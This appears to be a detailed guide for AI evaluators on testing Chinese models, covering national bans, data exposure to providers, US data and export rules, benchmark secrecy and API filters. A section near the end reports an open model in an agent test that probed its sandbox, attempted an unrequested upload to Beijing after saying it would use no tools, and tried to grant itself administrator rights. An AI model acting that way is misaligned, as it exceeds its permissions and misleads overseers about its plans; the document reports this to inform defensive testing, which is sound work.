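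### What private testers can still do

As of early December 2026, the US appears to have no general federal ban on private use of Chinese models. A private American company, a private university or an individual with no relevant government contract can generally still open an account, send queries, download weights and publish the results, subject to the provider's terms, export rules and ordinary criminal law.

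In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from importing AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that the bill could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime punishable by prison. It contained no obvious protection for safety researchers. The bill has not become law and, like other unfinished bills, will lapse in January 2027.

The debate revived in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that was good at writing software and that anyone could download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an August article republished by CNAS, recommends gathering more evidence about Chinese models, so that government and industry can manage their risks, and acting directly to weaken the companies that make them. It opposes both banning the models and ignoring the risks. It accuses Chinese developers of smuggling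 American-designed chips, renting computers in overseas data centres to avoid export controls, and training their models on the answers of American ones.

The article's best evidence of danger comes from CAISI, which had published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams or running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

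That is a good reason to be careful about putting the model in a product, but a weaker reason to ban it. Criminals can keep the weights they have already downloaded and won't care whether using them is legal, so a ban would mostly affect people who obey it, including the testers who find these problems.

Opponents of restrictions also make a commercial argument. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the security concerns and told the news site Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so he wasn't neutral, but start-ups and universities do save money by using good free models. Just Security complains that an industry letter of 27 July on open-weight models didn't mention China.

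The CNAS approach would suit outside evaluators much better than a ban because it depends on their work. But it could still make that work harder, since Alibaba or Moonshot may be less willing to approve hostile prompts from American testers while the US government is openly trying to weaken Chinese developers.

So far the US government has chosen narrower measures, such as the DHS order. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, in which Chinese companies use computing power in other countries. The rule is aimed at developers, not people who query their models.

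Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DHS order to also affect how private software firms and cloud providers choose models. A cloud company with federal customers might find it easier to stop hosting DeepSeek than to keep two catalogues. Private testers could then still legally use the model, but they would have fewer American hosts to rent it from.

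### Bans on officials' devices in other countries

Outside the United States, governments have most often responded by removing DeepSeek from their own computers. Public servants can't use it at work, but everyone else can.

On 4 February 2025, the head of **Australia's** Home Affairs department ordered federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices and to prevent new installations. The order doesn't cover private citizens or most universities, but it appears to cover the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department. Exemptions seem to be available for national security and regulatory work. The institute would have to request one, and could make a reasonable case on either ground.

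**Taiwan** told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and confirmed a ban across the public sector a few days later. The ban covers public schools and state-owned companies, so it affects more researchers than Australia's does. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau still published the results of tests on five Chinese AI apps, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, so the government evidently has some way to authorise such work, at least for its security agencies.

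The **Czech Republic** banned DeepSeek's products in state administration on 9 July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. The warning appears to exclude DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally on machines that cannot contact the company's servers. A Czech government lab could therefore test downloaded weights on an isolated machine but would need permission to use the API.

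This rule is better than the American one. DHS could have made the same distinction and still kept DeepSeek's app off every official phone in the country.

### Measures that affect the public

Some governments have restricted DeepSeek or the app stores that offer it, usually under data protection law. These measures don't punish people for using the product.

**Italy's** data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025, after finding the company's answers about its practices inadequate. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores a day earlier. There is no sign that the authority has withdrawn the order. Italy's competition regulator closed a separate investigation in January 2026, after DeepSeek promised to warn Italian users more clearly about false answers. That promise suggests that Italians were still using the service despite the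 order.

An Italian institute wouldn't break the order by sending a query, because the order binds DeepSeek. But the company might refuse Italian accounts, and the institute would be asking it to process the account holder's personal data, which the authority prohibited. Running the open weights avoids both problems.

**South Korea's** measure was temporary. The privacy regulator announced on 17 February 2025 that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads while it fixed problems with its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Separate restrictions applied to ministries' computers, and a Korean government tester should check whether they also apply to the institute's network.

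**Germany** has not banned DeepSeek nationally. On 27 June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act because it transfers personal data to China. The companies had to review the report and decide whether to remove the app, and neither appears to have removed it. German testers could have used the API even if the app had been removed, because the API doesn't depend on an app store.

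The table shows what each measure means for a national testing institute. "In force" means that there is no public sign of repeal.

| Country | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can a national institute test DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ban on federal systems and devices, February 2025 | In force | Only with an exemption |
| Taiwan | Public-sector ban, January–February 2025 | In force | Security agencies have done so; others probably need approval |
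| Czech Republic | Ban in state administration, July 2025 | In force | Local weights apparently yes; API only with permission |
| Italy | Order to DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, January 2025 | In force | Weights yes; API access uncertain |
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, February 2025 | Ended April 2025 | Yes, subject to the institute's own device rules |
| Germany | Report to Apple and Google, June 2025 | No removal apparent | Yes |

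These measures all name DeepSeek, so they generally don't cover Qwen4-Max or Seed 2.1. The Australian order requires officials to get an exemption to open DeepSeek's website, but not to query Alibaba's newest model in Beijing. Their department's general security rules may still forbid it.

Britain appears to have no government-wide ban on DeepSeek, which leaves UK AISI in a better position than CAISI. UK AISI still needs approval from its own security staff and permission from the provider. If it tested a model under a US government contract, the American clause could also apply to it, since the clause covers foreign and American contractors and subcontractors alike.

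## Deciding what test material may be sent

Testers should assume that the provider can read and keep everything in a query. They can usually send public test questions to a Chinese service without much harm. Sending secret questions is riskier, and several owners of secret benchmarks avoid Chinese developers' own APIs. American testers also face legal limits on sending bulk personal data and unpublished weapons-related technology.

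### What a query gives away

The provider receives the identity behind the account, the question, any hidden instructions and any attached files. A Word document may contain its author's name outside the visible text, and a log file may list an institute's internal server addresses.

A long series of queries also reveals the tester's method to the provider. If the tester rephrases each request after a refusal, the provider can see the jailbreak strategy. The answer key normally stays with the tester, but the provider also receives it if the tester asks the same model to grade the answers.

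The subjects of test questions can reveal what the tester worries about. If a government institute sends 300 questions about attacking one make of industrial controller, the provider could reasonably guess that the government depends on that controller or thinks it is vulnerable.

The most obvious misuse is training on secret questions. A company could do this without bad faith, by saving prompts in its logs and later using a sample of the logs as training data. If a model could solve a share *p* of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *m*, its expected score is *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). For example, a model that could solve 40% of the questions unaided but has memorised a quarter of the answers would be expected to score 55%.

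The provider receives the questions without the correct answers, so it would have to produce those, perhaps with a stronger model or paid experts. Safety tests are easier to spoil because the desired answer is often a refusal. The provider could train its model to refuse the 500 harmful requests it had seen without making the model any safer on other harmful requests.

A provider could also recognise a tester by its questions. If an institute sends the same distinctive questions every few months, the provider could identify it and give it special treatment, even if a different department opened the account.

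There appears to be no public case of a Chinese developer training on questions taken from a tester's API traffic. Comparisons of old and new tests provide weaker evidence. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* found that Western models lost 10% of their performance on a fresh set of maths questions, while Chinese models lost 21%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven (p = 0.09). The author says the result isn't strong evidence of contamination, meaning test questions getting into training data. Even if contamination caused the drop, the older questions could have come from public websites rather than from API traffic.

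### What the Chinese state can ask for

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law says that organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. The 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Officials must first get approval, but a company would have little chance of defeating a request in court.

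Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese laws, has argued that Article 7 is less sweeping than foreign governments often claim. More importantly for a tester, he also thinks this makes little practical difference, because the state has other ways to pressure companies.

The state could get a tester's prompts under these laws, but that doesn't mean it has done so. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance bodies, but the US government published no evidence. A university testing arithmetic could reasonably ignore this risk. An institute whose questions reveal weaknesses in its own country's networks should plan as if Chinese intelligence will read those questions.

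### The evidence on DeepSeek

Most of the public evidence about data handling concerns DeepSeek and dates from early 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular. Much of it is about the consumer app, so not all of it applies to API users.

An earlier version of DeepSeek's privacy policy said that the company stored users' information on servers in China. The data it listed as collected included prompts, uploaded files, chat history, network addresses and "keystroke patterns or rhythms". Testers should read the current version. According to Bot Mutiny, the DHS order warns that DeepSeek may "digitally fingerprint" users, meaning identify them from the characteristics of their devices.

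On 29 January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz found it by mapping DeepSeek's public web addresses and noticing two unusual open ports. The database held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including chat histories and secret access keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

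The database Wiz found is the DeepSeek finding most relevant to testers, because it exposed readable prompts on the company's own servers that could be obtained without a legal order or an intelligence agency. It is unclear whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did. This was a basic flaw at a company growing extremely fast, and it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's security in late 2026.

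In a study published on 6 February 2025, NowSecure, a mobile app testing company, examined the code of DeepSeek's iPhone app and monitored its traffic on a real phone. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, and where it did encrypt data, it used an outdated method with a key written into the app. It also sent data to servers run by ByteDance's cloud business. The DHS order cites this study. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Calling the API from a script avoids the app's flaws, but the queries still reach DeepSeek.

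After an inquiry, South Korea's privacy regulator reported on 24 April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to ByteDance's Volcano Engine, which it said it used to improve security and the user experience. It stopped sending prompts there on 10 April, and the regulator told it to delete those already transferred. During the inquiry, DeepSeek also gave users a way to opt out of having their prompts used for training.

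The Korean finding shows that a prompt sent to one Chinese developer can reach a company owned by another. A tester who asks a provider about data retention should also ask which subcontractors receive the prompts.

### Other providers and servers outside China

Less is known about other Chinese providers, but the DeepSeek findings don't imply that its rivals are safer. In 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five Chinese AI apps and reported problems with data collection or permissions in all of them, with more in Alibaba's Tongyi than in DeepSeek. Taiwan's government has an obvious interest in the result, and because the bureau tested phone apps, its findings show what the apps collect but not what the companies do with API queries.

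Alibaba Cloud has said in its documentation that it does not use Model Studio customers' data to train models. This promise is useful, but outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't cover whether staff can read prompts when investigating abuse, and a batch of harmful requests is likely to trigger such an investigation.

Using a server outside China reduces some of the risk. For example, Chinese police could not simply seize the servers in Alibaba's Singapore region. But the parent companies remain in China, and if engineers in Hangzhou can log in to the Singapore servers, Chinese officials could ask them to do so. A tester should therefore ask who can access stored prompts and from which countries, as well as where the servers are.

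An American reseller doesn't necessarily keep data away from the developer either. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next*, Vercel's page for an Alibaba model on its gateway, says that use of the model is subject to Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies. That doesn't prove that Alibaba receives every prompt, but a tester with secret questions should find out whether it does before sending them.

### How benchmark owners protect secret questions

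ARC Prize Foundation, a US nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, has an unusually detailed public policy on sharing test material. Its *ARC Prize Verified* requires every provider whose model the foundation tests to make a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the test data. The foundation still calls the puzzles it sends "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak. It keeps a fully private set for its competition, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that set as "theoretically free from leakage".

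The foundation replaces its benchmark with a new version roughly once a year, which limits how long a leak matters. It also compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles. In the first version of ARC-AGI, the public puzzles are easier, so models should do better on them. If that advantage shrinks, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. The foundation turns off web search during tests, since a model that searches for a puzzle discloses it to the search engine.

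The policy has no special rule for Chinese companies. Alibaba could qualify for the main leaderboard if it signed the agreement and met the other conditions, which for a commercial API include revenue of more than $10 million a month. Zero retention might be difficult for an endpoint in Beijing because China requires network logs to be kept for six months. Those logs don't have to include the full text of each prompt, so the agreement would need to specify exactly what Alibaba keeps.

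Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does not appear to have published a general rule on Chinese APIs, but it has avoided using one for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard maths problems, nearly all of them secret. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, "for data security". It first checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well on Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own API.

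The precaution gave DeepSeek's score a larger margin of error because Epoch tested fewer problems. Fireworks' API failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 of the 290 secret problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers, retrying each until it got an answer. Epoch released version 2 of the benchmark, which has 338 problems, in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru.

*how far behind are open models*, a post by the team behind the secret coding benchmark WeirdML, says that WeirdML, Epoch and the AI testing organisation METR also use outside hosts to protect their questions from Chinese developers. It warns that software faults at these hosts sometimes degrade a model's performance slightly, which would make Chinese models look weaker than they are. All these examples rely on open weights, but nobody outside Alibaba can host Qwen4-Max without Alibaba's cooperation, so the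 owner of a secret benchmark has to trust Alibaba or leave the model out.

FrontierMath also shows that a test can be secret from some companies but not others. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 original questions, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. DeepSeek could fairly object that one of its main rivals has seen most of a test that Epoch keeps from DeepSeek. This is a good reason to compare the two companies' scores cautiously, but giving DeepSeek the questions too would only make the test less useful.

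Publishing results can also leak questions. Epoch AI publishes full transcripts only for the public FrontierMath problems. For several other benchmarks, it puts transcripts behind a check that blocks automated programs. CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks secret.

When Arena, the leaderboard company, tests an unreleased model, it removes personal and sensitive data from users' conversations and shares them with the developer to help improve the model. This suits Arena because its users keep supplying new questions. An institute with 300 expert-written problems, each of which took days to write, can't replace them as easily and so can't share them as freely.

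### The US rule on bulk personal data

The US Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts deals that give China access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and also covers five other countries, including Russia and Iran. It binds US citizens and residents, as well as American companies and universities, and it applies above these thresholds:

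| Data about people in the US | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as data on a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
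| Linked identifiers, such as a passport number with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

The rule adds up the data an American gives the same company over 12 months, so splitting a file into small batches doesn't keep it below the minimum. Data with the names removed still counts. The rule has no minimum for certain data about US government staff or sensitive government sites.

A paid API subscription counts as a "vendor agreement" under the rule, because a company provides a service in exchange for payment. It is a covered transaction only if the tester uses it to give a Chinese company access to data above a threshold. Uploading 12,000 American patients' records to DeepSeek is therefore covered, but sending it 1,000 maths problems is not.

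Covered vendor agreements are generally legal if the American customer meets CISA's security requirements, which are meant to stop the Chinese company from seeing data it could link to a person. Encryption alone can't do this with a language model, because the provider must decrypt the records to process them. The tester would have to alter the data enough that the company couldn't link it to a person, and meet audit and record-keeping duties. The rule bans the transaction outright if it involves genomic data above the threshold.

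Using Alibaba's Singapore endpoint probably wouldn't avoid the rule, which covers companies based in China and any company, wherever it is, that they own at least half of. The rule generally doesn't bind a British university, because it isn't a US person. But British and EU data protection law has no 10,000-person minimum, so sending even one patient's record to China would need a legal basis and safeguards.

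The rule exempts official US government business. This covers federal employees, as well as contractors and grant recipients doing the work the government pays them for. CAISI, or a university whose federal grant includes the test, could therefore send covered data without breaking this rule. The exemption doesn't override the DHS order against DeepSeek or a hospital's duty to protect patient records.

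Few evaluations need real personal data in these quantities. A tester can invent 150 patients to check whether a model gives sound medical advice. The rule is more likely to matter when a tester gives an agent a real database to work with, because a single attached file can exceed the threshold even if thousands of typed questions would not.

### Export controls on weapons-related questions

Sending technical information to a server in China can count as an export. In the US, the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, the State Department controls military technical data, and the Energy Department regulates nuclear assistance. Military technical data can almost never be sent legally, because US policy is to refuse licences for China. Britain and the EU also control electronic transfers of listed technology.

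Most test questions are not controlled. The question "How would I make a nerve agent?", for example, contains no useful technology, even though the answer might be alarming. American rules also generally exempt published information, so a question drawn from a textbook or a public benchmark should be safe. The risk is in unpublished details. An expert who describes nine steps of a production process and asks the model to correct the tenth has included most of the process in the question.

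Testers can more easily export controlled information by mistake in conversations of several turns. If a model gives a faulty answer about a missile part and an engineer replies with the correct figure to see whether the model can continue, the engineer has exported that figure. It is safer to write every follow-up message in advance and have an export control specialist check them all.

The exception in American rules for some encrypted transfers doesn't help with prompts sent to a Chinese AI service. The exception applies only if the information stays encrypted from sender to intended recipient and isn't stored in China, but an AI provider has to read a prompt to answer it. A Singapore endpoint raises the same problem if the provider's Chinese staff can see the prompts.

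A question that export law allows can still be unwise to send. A set of questions built entirely from published papers could show a foreign government which combination of facts worries American experts. Government institutes may classify such a set for that reason, and classified material can't go to any commercial API that the government hasn't cleared for it.

### Example: sorting 1,000 questions

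Suppose a private American university wants to test Qwen4-Max with a suite of 1,000 questions through Alibaba's Beijing endpoint. Alibaba has agreed to the test but not to zero data retention. The team sorts the questions into groups before sending any, and puts a question that fits two groups into the more restricted one.

| Group | Questions | Send to Beijing? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 | Yes | None needed |
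| Secret | 350 | No | Run them on open models in-house |
| Personal data | 150 | No | Replace real people with invented ones |
| Weapons-related | 100 | No | Have a specialist identify those based only on published facts |

If the team sends only the 400 public questions, the margin of error for a score near 50% rises only from about 3 percentage points, with the full suite, to about 5. The team can still use the public questions to measure how often Qwen4-Max refuses the harmful requests among them, how much its answers vary between repeats, and whether it behaves differently in Chinese and English. It can also compare the model with others on the same questions.

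The team can't tell how well Qwen4-Max handles questions it has never seen. Across 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models* found that the best open models were 4–6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private tests. Qwen4-Max is closed, so those figures don't apply to it directly, and faults at outside hosts may explain part of the difference. Even so, a good score on 400 public questions should not reassure a government that wants to know what the model can do.

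The university could use Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are public, to roughly estimate Qwen4-Max's score on the secret questions. Suppose it runs Qwen3.8-Max in-house and gets 70% on the public questions and 55% on the secret ones. If Qwen4-Max then scores 75% on the public questions, a reasonable guess for the secret ones is about 60%. This guess could be wrong because Alibaba changed the architecture and may have changed the training data too.

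The team could also send 100 of the secret questions to Qwen4-Max once, at the end of the test, and then retire them. With 400 public and 100 secret questions of similar difficulty, the team could reliably detect a gap of about 11 points or more between the two scores. That would reveal serious contamination but miss a mild case. The other 250 secret questions would remain available for later models.

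### When the model sends data itself

Sorting the questions isn't enough if the model is an agent, since an agent can read files and run commands that the tester didn't choose. In Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, the open Alibaba model tried to upload a file to Beijing. Cohere cites the case in its post of 26 October 2026, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, to argue that running a model in-house does not by itself keep data safe.

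The task, from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work, was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools it had and read the network settings. It then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

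The upload attempt failed because the model's commands ran in a sandbox with no outside network connection. Cohere noticed the attempt because it also recorded blocked commands. On an ordinary developer's laptop, the upload request would have left the machine.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. But an agent test that runs 500 tasks five times each, with 40 calls per run, makes 100,000 calls, so at Cohere's upper limit a tester should expect this to happen about once.

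Cohere then tested what triggered the behaviour by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it write the rest. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). Adding an instruction to save a download raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%.

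Those percentages are weak evidence about normal use, because a language model given half a download command is likely to complete it with a web address. Cornelißen also objects that Cohere published only one trace of the original incident and that nobody ran the same test on models such as Llama or DeepSeek. The model also produced addresses for Amazon and Microsoft servers. When the news site VentureBeat looked for the Beijing storage location, it didn't exist, though it may have existed during the test.

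Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It seems much more likely to be a leftover from training than espionage. Alibaba probably trained the model in practice environments that used Alibaba's own cloud storage, and the model may sometimes repeat what it learned there. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that one early sceptic studied the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence of a planted backdoor. Alibaba had not commented by the following day. Cohere sells its own models to governments and benefits if they distrust Chinese ones.

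Other developers had seen similar behaviour. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) mentions an August report of a Qwen3.8 model producing Alibaba storage links that nobody had asked for, and a September project that logged eleven requests to one Alibaba address. These cases make a one-off fault in Cohere's system a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the behaviour was intentional.

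The same precautions work whatever the intent. Agents should have no internet access by default, and the tester should open only the connections that a task needs. Cornelißen also recommends blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys and keeping real passwords out of the test environment. In a separate test, the model tried to give itself administrator rights inside its container, so testers should disable the Linux feature that it used. They should also monitor the model's commands as well as its stated plans, because Cohere warns that a reasoning trace can't be relied on for security.

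With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, a sandbox protects less, because the contents of any file the agent opens go to Alibaba with the next query. A firewall cannot block this without also ending the test, since the test needs the same connection. The tester should therefore build the sandbox entirely from invented files.

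## Choosing a route and checking which model answered

The route a tester uses to reach a model can change the answers. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty AI models questions about company annual reports. Moonshot's API rejected 20 of his questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", including some about Nintendo's accounts. Kimi answered all 20 when he sent them again through NanoGPT, a gateway, so testing only through the gateway would not have revealed that Moonshot's API blocks them.

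### Five lawful routes

| Route | Who sees the queries | Whose terms apply | Version served | Possible volume | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's international endpoint | The developer | The developer's international terms | May lag behind the mainland version | Usually high on a paid account | What foreign API customers get |
| Cloud platform outside China | The cloud company, perhaps the developer too | The cloud company's, often with the developer's added | Whatever copy the developer supplied | Usually high | The model as that cloud runs it |
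| Gateway | The gateway and whoever runs the model | The gateway's and usually the developer's | Uncertain | The lower of two companies' limits | That gateway's service on those dates |
| Partner institution in China | The partner and the developer | Mainland terms and Chinese law | Mainland | Depends on the partner's account | What mainland customers get |
| Access agreed with the developer | The developer, which knows it is a test | A negotiated contract | Whatever the developer supplies | By agreement | What the supplied model can do |

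The international endpoint is the sensible default if it has the right model. Request limits are rarely a problem on a large paid service. In March 2026, according to JadeGate, Alibaba allowed 30,000 requests a minute to Qwen3-Max, shared across all of an account's keys. It seemed to enforce the limit by the second, so a burst of more than 500 requests in one second could fail. DeepSeek's free tier allowed about two requests a minute, so a 2,000-prompt test would take nearly 17 hours. Moonshot's service sometimes ran out of computing power during Beijing office hours. A script should log such failures separately so they aren't counted as refusals.

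Most Chinese models on American clouds are open, because a cloud company can offer a closed model only if the developer supplies the weights or forwards the queries.

When a provider won't register foreigners, a tester may be able to reach its model through a gateway, but this is lawful only if the gateway has the right to sell the model in the tester's country. According to JadeGate, OpenRouter, one such gateway, charges a markup of roughly 10–20%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documented channels from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that get round a provider's regional restrictions. A documented channel names its upstream supplier and the company behind it, publishes its terms, and sells only in authorised regions. Individuals often run shadow APIs, which usually hide where their access comes from.

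Zhang and colleagues also suggest that co-authors in a supported region run the official queries. They meant this for researchers who can't reach American models, but it also works for researchers abroad who can't reach Chinese ones. A university in Shanghai could run the prompts on its own verified account and share the answers. It should not lend out its login, and it should approve every prompt in advance because it carries more of the legal risk.

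A developer that agrees to testing could give the tester things that ordinary customers don't get, such as a frozen version of the model or the ability to turn its filters on and off. Agreed access is the best route for measuring what a model can do, but a poor one for measuring what the public receives, since the developer could prepare a special version. The tester can reduce this problem by getting the developer's consent to repeat a random sample of the prompts through an ordinary account at an unannounced time.

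The most informative way to study refusals in Qwen4-Max would be to run the full test on an international endpoint, if Alibaba offers one, and have a partner repeat a smaller version on the Beijing endpoint. Testing through a gateway adds little unless the study is about the gateway itself.

### Waiting for the weights, or testing a sibling

Some testers can avoid the closed service by waiting for the developer to publish the model and then running it locally, as they could with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But they can't determine from a local copy how the service behaved before the release, or whether the developer changed the model before publishing it.

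*SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark of how completely models gather information, reports that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B did badly on Chinese history when accessed through Alibaba Cloud. The cloud's filter had blocked every step of the work on three political figures, Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Chinese history accounted for 97.9% of all blocks. A local copy would not have had this filter, so testing one would have revealed little about Alibaba's service.

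DeepSeek's R1 model censors some prompts even when it runs privately, so some of its censorship is in the weights and not in the service's filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 of these prompts, which three Western models don't treat as harmful. Only 2.7% of R1's censored answers were explicit refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. A script that counted only phrases such as "I cannot help" would have missed nearly all the censored answers.

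The same prompts show why a related open model is a weak substitute for a closed one. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, yet V3 censored only about 13% of them. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censors. Still, nobody could have predicted R1's behaviour on these topics by testing V3.

The team can't learn Qwen4-Max's refusal rate by testing Qwen3.8-Max, but it can use Qwen3.8-Max to find ambiguous prompts, fix its scoring script and measure how much answers vary between repeats. It can do this rehearsal in-house, without using up its allowance on the closed service.

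### Filters in the app, the API and the gateway

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of Chinese chat services. In March 2025 they asked five services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times. This table shows how many of the 240 question versions each service blocked at least once.

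| Service | Blocked at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

Software outside the model can block a response at several stages. A service can reject the question before it reaches the model, stop after a web search, or remove an answer the model has written. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content warning. A tester relying on the screen would have wrongly recorded that the model refused.

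Web search can also affect the result. DeepSeek answered 22.4% of the questions where it completed a search and 88.3% of those where it skipped the search. The search may not have caused the whole gap, since DeepSeek may search more often on sensitive topics. Still, DeepSeek could look much more open in an API test with search turned off than in the app.

The services blocked nearly the same questions in every run, but the answers they removed varied. Of the 349 cases in which a service removed an answer, only 29 recurred in all five runs, so repeating a test the next day would produce a different list of blocks.

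According to Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, Ablove and colleagues found the same blocking and the same servers when they tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. This is some evidence against separate filters for different foreign countries, but not against separate mainland and international endpoints. Companies may also have divided their services further since then.

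APIs have filters too. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, Moonshot's API rejected 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. These rejections were part of the reason Kimi appeared cautious about propaganda. Counting them as the model's own refusals credits Kimi with recognising harm, when the filter may have blocked the prompts only because of their topic.

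Ordinary text can also trigger a filter. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Z.ai's API rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 encyclopedia summaries, and Moonshot's rejected most of them. Long prompts are more likely to be rejected because a single passage can trigger the filter. If one passage in a thousand does so, a 100-passage prompt has about a 10% chance of rejection and a 1,024-passage prompt about 64%.

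Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. To find the passages responsible, the researchers counted a prompt as blocked after a single block, but as passing only after three passes in a row. This rule is good for locating triggers but unsuitable for estimating a refusal rate, because it counts a prompt as blocked if any one of three tries is blocked.

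Inconsistency also weakens Spörer's comparison a little, because a few of his 20 refused questions might have been answered on a second try at Moonshot's own API. Kimi K2.6 is an open model, so NanoGPT could in principle have sent the requests to another host, although Spörer says they went to Moonshot. Neither explanation seems likely to account for all 20 changed answers if the gateway did what he says.

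Gateways such as OpenRouter don't reliably remove filters. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, the closed model Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive prompts sent through OpenRouter. Spörer sent Qwen3 Max 2,967 financial questions through OpenRouter and got no refusals, but he warns that this result may not hold for Alibaba's own endpoint.

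A tester can often tell from the form of a refusal whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) separates error messages, canned refusals and generated refusals. A canned refusal repeats the same wording for different questions, while a generated one varies with the question. Errors and canned refusals usually come from a filter, and generated refusals usually come from the model's training. This check requires only that the tester keep the error codes and full replies, but it can mislead because a model can also learn a stock phrase.

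### Silent updates and compression

Developers make many changes to the model behind a name without announcing them, although DeepSeek did announce that it was rerouting V4-Pro requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes on 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights should have stayed the same.

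Such a change doesn't necessarily mean the host has switched models. The host may have updated its software, moved to different chips or compressed the weights, which saves money but can make the model slightly worse. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) argues that the quality buyers get from an open model depends on the host and that they have to measure it.

Speed is poor evidence of what a host is running. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a comparison over about a million requests, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced text about 90% faster through a router that chose among hosts than through official access. The faster hosts might have had better chips or a compressed model, and the speed test could not distinguish the two.

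### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

If the weights are public, a tester can run them and check whether an endpoint gives the same kind of answers. The answers won't be identical, because language models choose words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this comparison.

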